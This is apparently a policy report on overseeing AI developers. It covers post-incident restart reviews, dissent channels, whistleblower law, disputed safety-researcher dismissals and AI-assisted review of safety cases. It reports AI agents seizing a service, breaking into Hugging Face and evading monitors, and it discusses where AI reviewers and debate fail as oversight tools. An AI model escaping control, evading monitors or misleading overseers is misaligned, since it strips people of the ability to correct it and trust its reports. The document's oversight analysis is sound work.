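After six months, the committee should compare the team's objections with what happened. If the team has objected to every plan and nothing seems to have gone wrong, the committee needs a different team, or perhaps more rigorous checks for failures.

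### Restarting a training run within 48 hours

Suppose a company pauses a large training run because its agents have taken control of a service they were only supposed to use. Engineers fix the vulnerabilities they can find in a day, and management wants to restart the run the next day.

METR's three reviews took between four and ten weeks, which is too slow. In a letter about Anthropic's own incidents, published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked the company whether it would hold comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review. They noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. It is easier for a company to delay a run that hasn't started than to pause one that has and leave its chips idle.

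The committee could fit in a smaller exercise by calling in people it had already appointed and cleared, giving them the incident records at once, and asking for one page within 24 hours. The case for restarting probably assumes that the engineers found every hole, that the agents won't look for others, and that staff will notice in time if they do.

Anyone can test the last of these using the dates of OpenAI's incident. In May, about two weeks passed before any employee is known to have seen the agents' message board. In July, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days after the evaluations resumed, so if staff need two weeks to notice, they will be too late.

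But the red team would have needed to know what happened in May, and the leaders of OpenAI's response did not. A team that read only their summary would have missed the message board too. OpenAI kept a copy of the crashed service that presumably held messages going back to May, so a team with access to it would have had a fair chance of finding them.

The delay may be cheaper than it looks. If idle chips cost $3 million a day, waiting two days costs $6 million. If a second escape would cost the company $300 million, the wait pays for itself if it cuts the chance of one by at least 2 percentage points. Management might answer that the chance was only 1 percent to begin with, and the red team could then ask for the evidence behind that estimate.

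The committee also has to decide beforehand what happens if the team runs out of time. If the run restarts automatically, management can cut the review short by delaying records. Keeping the run paused until the team finishes would give the team an unintended veto. A sensible rule would keep the run paused while management still owes the team records, and otherwise have the committee decide after 48 hours based on whatever the team has found. The committee might also let the company restart only the parts of training in which the model has no tools or network access. This assumes the committee has authority over restarts, which is unclear even at OpenAI.

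## Dissent channels that reach the overseer

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The attack on Hugging Face confirmed the employees' concern, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. There is no public sign that the safety committee ever heard the warning, which would have made a red team's job easier that July.

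A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to raise disagreements with overseers without going through their managers. Unlike a red team member assigned to criticize, an employee who uses the channel already believes the objection.

### Permitted, protected and mandated dissent

At the imaginary company, the engineer who got the model to break into the test network in 18 per cent of attempts thinks the safety committee should see that figure. The company's rules determine what happens next.

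If the company permits dissent, an employee can object in a meeting, but her manager can still leave the figure out. If the company protects dissent, she can take the figure to the committee and nobody may punish her for it, but she has to find the committee and it can ignore her. If the company mandates dissent, she only has to write her objection down, and management must forward it to the committee or record a reply to it before the decision.

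A mandate does little without protection, because frightened people won't write anything down. Suppose that five engineers know about a problem and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 41 per cent.

Whistleblowing to the public differs from these channels because the employee gives the information to a journalist or posts it online. That may be the only option left when overseers won't listen. But it can permanently expose secrets, and the overseer often learns of the problem at the same time as everyone else. In Cohen's dialogue, commanders argue in private and then carry out the decision, which is fair to them only if somebody with authority hears the argument.

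### The Joint Chiefs

The clearest mandate for a dissent channel is in the law on the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman. Until 1986 the chiefs advised the president as a group, and they often watered down their advice until they could all agree to it. The Goldwater-Nichols Act made the chairman alone the president's principal military adviser. That gave the president clearer advice but also let one officer decide which disagreements the president heard.

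Congress knew from Vietnam that a chairman of the Joint Chiefs could keep the other chiefs' dissent from the president. H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, argues in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that General Maxwell Taylor, chairman from 1962 to 1964, kept Johnson from hearing how strongly the other chiefs disagreed with him. Under section 151 of Title 10 of the US Code, any chief may now give the chairman a differing opinion, and the chairman must present it at the same time as his own advice. He must also have procedures to keep such opinions from unduly delaying that advice.

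The government publishes no count of how often the chiefs use this right. The right also depends on a chief being willing to disagree. General Shinseki's estimate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers became public in February 2003 because a senator asked him for it, and the deputy defence secretary dismissed it within days. Still, the rule about timing is worth copying, because a director can act on the engineer's objection if it arrives with the release proposal but not if it arrives a month later.

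### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to disagree with foreign policy, though not to complain about their managers. Messages go to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which passes them to the secretary of state and other senior officials. Under the department's manual, the planners acknowledge a message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The manual also forbids reprisals.

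Diplomats usually send only a handful of dissent messages a year, and there is no reliable public figure for how many changed a policy or harmed a career. The best-known cases are discouraging. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a cable with 20 signatures protesting his government's silence about the Pakistani army's massacres. The policy stayed the same, and Blood lost his post. In 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

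The channel worked better in July 2021, when 23 members of the embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left and urging the department to begin an evacuation by 1 August. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read the cable and said he took it into account. The warning had reached the right person a month before Kabul fell on 15 August, but that was not enough. When Congress later demanded the cable, Blinken at first resisted, arguing that publicity would deter future dissenters, then let some members read a redacted copy.

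### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resembles an AI company most closely of the three, because its staff argue about engineering. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose one member. A senior manager then decides in writing, normally within about four months, and the employee can appeal.

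This procedure also gets only a few cases a year, and the NRC often keeps its original decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014, and again on appeal, but it had to give technical reasons that other engineers could check.

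A dissent channel with no firm deadline can produce an answer too late to inform the decision. In the early 1990s, Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to rules that let plants keep running with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes. Outside experts who advise the commission did not report on his objections until 2001, a year after a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York. They did not endorse his whole case but thought several of his points needed more work.

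In the agency's own reviews, some employees who had formally dissented said their careers had suffered for it. These accounts are self-reported, and too few people use the procedures to reliably estimate how often reprisals occur.

### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 also added protections for AI developers' staff to California's Labor Code. They combine protected dissent with a weak mandate.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would qualify, but a contractor or salesperson with the same information would not. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose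 a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

An employee who sues over a reprisal has to show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

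Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and its response. To update someone it can't identify, a company needs a two-way system, such as a private mailbox the employee opens with a code. Anonymity gives little protection when only two or three people could have known the facts.

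The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should get the same documents under the memorandum with California.

SB 53 thus gives directors regular reports of problems that managers aren't allowed to filter, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2022. But the reports can be three months apart. If an engineer had objected on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff advised that the run need not stop, the directors might not have read the objection until late September. The company also doesn't have to respond to the substance of a report before going ahead with the decision it concerns.

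Some objections are also harder to raise under the law. An employee can report that the company has broken its own published framework, but OpenAI's newer framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company. An employee worried about unmonitored tests of an unreleased model might therefore have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office receives from these employees. The summaries should give the first official figures on how often employees use the law.

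### European law and the federal bill

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects many more people than SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, it also protects people who go public, if they first reported the problem and got no proper action in time, or if they had good reason to think that the public was in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would be useless or risky.

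| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and directors | Employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a serious danger |
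| Who may receive it | State or federal officials, managers, some colleagues | The company or a public authority, and the public in some cases | The company, federal officials or Congress |
| Reply owed | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback normally in 3 months | None specified |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |

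The European Commission's AI Office has also run a secure tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. It is unclear how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco, because each EU country implements the directive through its own law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill with support from both parties. It would let an employee who suffered a reprisal complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away. As of mid-November 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it. Neither the bill nor the directive would require a company to send an objection to its directors.

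### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees at the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also took part in the investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

Some of the facts are undisputed. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra's design revealed less of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who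 had investigated the attack. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies, since one of its engineers had earlier been arrested on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

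The three researchers deny leaking anything confidential. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The case against her is particularly unclear because OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

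On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them.

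OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. In their note, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the three that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry. The three had addressed their letter to the safety committee, which oversees their former managers, but the committee does not seem to have replied publicly.

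OpenAI may have punished dissent, a real breach of confidentiality, or both. It may also have evidence that it has good reason to keep private. The disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that would have helped either side.

A similar dispute followed Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024. He said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security, and had later dismissed him over a document he shared with outside researchers. OpenAI said his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

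### What a mandated channel would have changed

A mandate would probably have helped most with the earlier warning about monitoring. The two employees told executives, the executives answered, and as far as the public knows the matter ended there. Under a mandate, the committee would have received both the warning and the answer. A director with no technical training could then have asked which tests were running without monitors, and "the models have to ship on time" would have looked like a poor answer. The committee might still have accepted that answer, or found that it had no authority over tests. But it would have known months before July that two people close to the work were worried.

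Balesni says he had already discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. There is no record of what either did with it. A mandate would have forced management to say in writing whether it accepted the proposal and why. He would still have had a reason to talk to outsiders, because he wanted an agreement between companies.

A dissent channel might not have saved their jobs, since it couldn't protect someone who really had leaked secrets. SB 53 might not help them much either, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. They would have to argue that OpenAI dismissed them for the concerns they raised internally.

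The channel could, however, have given someone other than management the job of checking the company's account. If OpenAI had been required to send the committee its written reasons and evidence before dismissing anyone on a safety team, Kolter and his colleagues could have compared its account of the Signal chats with Korbak's. They probably still can, using the committee's right to information from OpenAI's leadership. The House Democrats sent Sam Altman questions about the dismissals on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November, but they have no comparable access.

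### Venting, leaks and too many messages

A dissent channel can help management ignore dissent. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Johnson administration, wrote in The Atlantic in 1968 that officials who doubted the Vietnam War got a regular hearing, felt they had done their duty, and changed policy very little. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The State Department's record since then suggests that prompt replies don't solve the problem, because the people replying have usually made up their minds.

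Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found some evidence on the other side. They studied internal reports from employees at more than a thousand American companies. Companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may get their employees to speak up more. Most of the reports also concerned matters such as harassment and fraud, which are easier to prove than the danger of an unreleased model.

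Leaks are a fair worry, since the most useful objections will often describe the most secret designs. But a message to directors stays inside the company, and directors have a duty to keep it confidential. Clear rules also help, because an employee who isn't sure what counts as a leak may stay silent even when the company would be happy for them to speak. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation.

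Too many messages seems the least likely problem for a dissent channel. The State Department and the NRC each employ thousands of people but receive only a few formal dissents a year. AI staff may be keener to object. *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, in The Straits Times, reports a claim by three fired researchers that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. But people who share an objection need only one answer, and even 60 separate objections a year, at half a day each, would take one analyst 30 days.

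### A channel with deadlines and written answers

A safety committee could combine the best parts of these models:

- Any employee or contractor who works on training, testing, security or deployment can send an objection, with or without a name. It goes to the committee's own staff, who acknowledge it within two working days, or the same day if it concerns a run in progress.
- A named executive answers in writing within ten working days, or before the decision if that comes sooner. The answer deals with the substance and names any evidence that would change the executive's mind.
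- The employee can respond once. The committee's staff then pass on the objection, the answer and the response, combining messages that make the same point.
- No proposal to train, resume, deploy or release goes to the committee without every unresolved objection attached. If there are none, the executive signs a statement to that effect.
- The committee records whether it accepts the objection, rejects it or wants another test, and gives a reason.
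- Management tells the committee, with written grounds and evidence, before it dismisses or demotes anybody on a safety, testing or security team. The rule covers the whole team, so the notice doesn't reveal who has used the channel.

An employee could abuse the channel by filing an objection the night before a release. The committee can then decide on the evidence it has, because an objector's right to an answer doesn't include a right to delay the release. Management could also answer every objection with the same polished paragraph, so the committee should check a few answers each year against the original records.

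The committee should publish how many objections it received, how many changed a decision, and how many of the signers still work at the company a year later. If staff submit no objections for a year, the committee could ask a few of them, chosen at random, whether they have any objections and whether they would dare to write them down.

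## AI systems as the overseer's reviewer

A safety committee with access to records and a working dissent channel would soon have more to read than its members and a small staff could manage. An AI system could help, as one did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In AI-assisted review, an overseer uses an AI system to read, check and question a developer's evidence. The overseer chooses the system and sees the results first, whereas the developer does both when it uses AI systems to monitor its own models.

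### Four tasks

Suppose the imaginary company sends its safety committee a 60-page safety case. It reports that the model broke into the test network in 4 per cent of attempts and leaves out the 18 per cent it managed with better tools. An AI system could do four things for a director:

1. Explain the document. The director pastes in a paragraph about the network test and asks what it means in plain English.
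2. Check it against raw records. The system compares the 4 per cent with the logs of the 50 attempts.
3. Find omissions. The system looks for results that ought to be in the safety case and aren't, such as the second test.
4. Advise on the decision. The director asks whether to approve the release.

The director should trust the system most to explain a paragraph, less to check figures against the log, and least to find omissions, because its answers get harder to check in that order. An engineer can compare an explanation with the paragraph and say in a minute whether it is right. If the system reports that a figure doesn't match the log, anyone can look at the two numbers. A report that everything matches is weaker evidence, because it doesn't give the director anything specific to check. A report that nothing is missing is weaker still, because an omission leaves no passage to examine.

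Advice is the hardest answer to check, and the director who most wants it is the least able to judge its quality. Advice combines all the earlier answers with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and making that judgment is the committee's job.

### Checking against records

Researchers usually test how well an AI system reviews a document by planting known errors in it and counting how many the system finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Reviewing a paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents.

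Human reviewers do worse than most people expect. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted. Those trials used other papers and other errors, so the results can't be compared directly with the AI system's, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a person would have caught what the AI system missed.

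GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each, but Litvak did not check how many were right. A committee could not follow up 51 comments on every safety case. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave twelve reviewing systems both the altered papers and clean copies. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent.

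Their results suggest that an overseer should give an AI reviewer detailed instructions and the ability to run code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and 37 per cent when given detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 per cent of the numerical errors with detailed instructions, and 91 per cent when it could also write and run code to check the arithmetic.

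The most relevant result for reviewing raw records comes from a test of AI systems on citation errors. One system had to fetch each cited paper and compare it with the claim. In astrophysics, it found 47 per cent of the errors, while no other system found more than 27 per cent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models' training data already covered the literature. A company's confidential test logs will not be in any model's training data, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide. The reviewer needs access to the logs and instructions that require it to open them.

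Even then, a system can cite the log without having read it properly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, didn't notice when whole rows and columns were swapped, and cited page numbers for some entries that appeared nowhere in the documents. Newer models would probably do better, but a director should still open a few of the pages that a system cites.

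### Finding omissions

The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the problem in medicine, where AI systems now draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered. An AI judge read the consultation transcript and graded each note. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower grade 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Asking the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times,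 helped only a little.

It helped more to have the system list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this method caught 25 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the good ones. Another caught 37 per cent, with 6 per cent false alarms. Both improved on the original question, which caught almost none, but they still missed most of the omissions. Fox works for Composo, which uses AI judges of this kind in its own product, and the main judges ran without the extended reasoning that usually helps models with hard tasks. But the weakness also appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at identifying what had been removed from a document, and did better when a marker showed where each gap was.

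A test register helps an AI system find what a safety case leaves out. The director should give the system the register and ask on which page of the safety case each of the 40 test results appears, rather than ask whether the safety case is complete. The omitted test with better tools will then be listed without a page number. This works only if the register lists every test.

People seem to have a different weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the errors, but caught omissions about as often as other errors. That is a reason to have a human reader look for omissions even if an AI system has already checked the figures.

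### Advice from one system or two

Churchill learned more about the German rocket by hearing Lindemann and Jones argue than he would have from either alone. Researchers have tried the same arrangement, which they call debate, with AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

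The best-known early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time. With one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, they were right 78 per cent of the time, and with a debate 88 per cent. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same three conditions. When the researchers made the systems more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

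In that experiment, software checked every quotation from the story and marked the genuine ones for the judges, so the debaters could not pass off an invented sentence as evidence. A director could insist on the same kind of check.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, which still left the judges wrong about two times in five. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. Groups that combined their answers by weighted vote improved from 46 to 65 per cent, which is mildly encouraging for committees.

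Replacing the human judge with a second AI system is riskier. In the same work, debate helped some AI judges and made others worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems, and weaker models judge the answers with or without a critic. The critic improved judging in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections. A single written critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

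A committee could ask a second AI system for one critique of the first system's advice, with quotations from the records, and have a person check the quotations.

### When the system is more persuasive than the overseer is informed

Advice could also be persuasive and wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The other person in each conversation rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by about 13.

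The AI systems seem to have won because they said more. They wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, and the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and listeners who heard more false ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05).

The participants were members of the public discussing British politics with a stranger, whereas directors reading a safety case would have staff to help them. The effect also faded, from about 13 points to 2 at a follow-up five to ten months later. But a committee usually decides on a release within days, too soon for the fading to help.

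Two other experiments are closer to the position of an overseer who can't check the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people who were initially unsure. False arguments were less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. Debate doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon, relied on its opening point or argued fallaciously. These tricks moved verdicts about 9 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical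 debate might mislead people less.

Directors have some defences, including limiting how much an AI system writes at once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI system's advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared when it had to write about 50 words at a time, at human speed. A director can ask for three claims with a source for each, and refuse to read more until somebody has checked them.

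Directors should also write down their own view before they read the AI system's. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial was very small, and the ratings may have been closer together simply because the critique was right. But a committee whose members all start from the same AI summary may lose the disagreements it most needs to hear.

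### Institutions that already use AI review

Some regulators already use AI systems to read companies' documents. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of drugs' side effects, among other things. The next month, some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. Elsa's work is mostly the first of the four tasks, and the agency's scientists can check the results because they know the subject.

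Scientific publishing has gone further. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from a commercial AI reviewer to their journals' submission process. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting and then surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. It also found that 49 per cent agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14 per cent disagreed.

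Boards rarely describe how their directors prepare for meetings, so it is hard to know how directors use AI to do so. A director who pastes confidential board papers into a public chatbot is also unlikely to disclose it.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An overseer who receives a list of problems wants to know how many are not on it. A layperson can estimate this by having two reviewers work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to a Danish study of migrating fish in 1896 and apply it to other searches.

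Suppose that the first reviewer finds 12 problems in a safety case, the second finds 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half of them. If that reviewer finds about half of all problems, then the 10 on the second list are half of the total, so there are about 20. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both.

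If one reviewer finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so they have probably missed about 4.

With such short lists, the estimate is rough. If there were really 20 problems and the two reviewers worked independently, the overlap would be 5, 6 or 7 in about 83 per cent of cases, giving estimates from 24 down to 17. Webster and Kemp also show that the standard formulas often underestimate the total. The director should use the estimate to decide whether to keep looking, and shouldn't quote it as a count.

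The bigger danger is that the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose there are still 20 problems, and the lists still have 12 and 10 entries, but 9 are on both. The formula now gives 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. The reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 9 = 13 different problems, so they appear to have found everything when they have missed seven. The more alike two reviewers are, the lower and less reliable the estimate becomes.

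AI systems often miss the same errors. If the eleven systems Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500. With 100 planted errors, he should have expected no such case, but he had seven. The systems also missed different errors, so together they found 93, while the best one alone found 71. A second AI reviewer is therefore well worth having, but agreement between the two is poor evidence that they have found every error.

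The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, the overlap test will become less reliable as the reviewers improve.

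A person is probably the best partner for an AI reviewer in this test, since the two are likely to miss different problems. The director should also have somebody compare the two lists carefully, because reviewers may describe the same problem in different words.

### Planting errors

The overseer can also measure how good a reviewer is before relying on it. Someone the committee trusts plants 20 errors in a copy of an old safety case and gives it to the system. Many useful errors take no technical skill to plant. A lawyer can change an 18 to a 4 in the summary but not in the appendix, swap two dates, or delete the sentence about how many attempts the staff made.

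If the system finds 14 of the 20, its detection rate is 70 per cent. If it then finds 21 genuine problems in the new safety case, the estimated total is 21 / 0.7 = 30, and it has missed about 9. Twenty errors give only a rough rate, though. The true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent, which would put the total between 24 and 46.

Three precautions make the test more useful:

- Count altered figures and deleted passages separately. A system that finds 9 of 10 altered figures and 1 of 10 deletions has an average of 50 per cent, which describes neither.
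- Make the errors hard enough. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of it, and he had to start again.
- Include a copy with nothing planted in it, and have an expert check the complaints the system makes about it. A system that complains about everything will find every planted error.

The planted errors may also differ from those in a real safety case. Management has had weeks to make its document consistent, so the remaining errors will probably be subtler than the ones a lawyer plants, and more of them will be omissions. The measured detection rate is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the rate for real errors.

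### Who made the reviewer

The best AI reviewer available to an overseer may come from the company under review. This could compromise the review in three ways. The company could have trained the system, even unintentionally, to rate the company's methods as sound. The company may also host the system on its own computers, where staff could see the committee's questions before the meeting. And the system may be closely related to the model it is reviewing and miss the same problems.

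METR and Redwood faced all three when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that Sol had taken part in. AI models have sometimes evaded the systems that monitor them, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a model will report honestly on itself or a related model.

A hosted system can also change without notice. Several of the models Litvak tested keep the same name when the provider updates them. A detection rate the committee measured in March may be a poor guide to the system it uses in June.

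| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer's model | The reviewer isn't a relative of the model under review | The rival may see secrets, and models from different developers still share many errors |
| A model with published weights | Nobody can watch the questions or change the reviewer | It may be weaker than the best closed models, and the overseer needs someone to run it |
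| A regulator's own installation of a closed model | The questions and records stay with the regulator, which decides when to update | A developer still built the model and has to agree to supply it |
| Human spot checks | A person may notice errors that the AI systems share | People can check only a small sample |

Using a rival company's model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer as another AI judge in 82 of the 83 cases where that judge was confidently wrong. Some of the answers counted as correct may have been wrong, but a committee could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. The company would also reasonably object to sending its unreleased safety case to a competitor's computers.

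Models with published weights have performed poorly so far, though those tested were mostly older or smaller. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine learning papers and tested two models with published weights. The models found 12 per cent of the errors, or 22 per cent after a one-sentence instruction to verify the claims. Half of their reviews of text-only copies described figures that the models had never received. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, two small models specially trained on reviews found less than 3 per cent of the errors. The overseer can plant errors to test whether a newer model is good enough.

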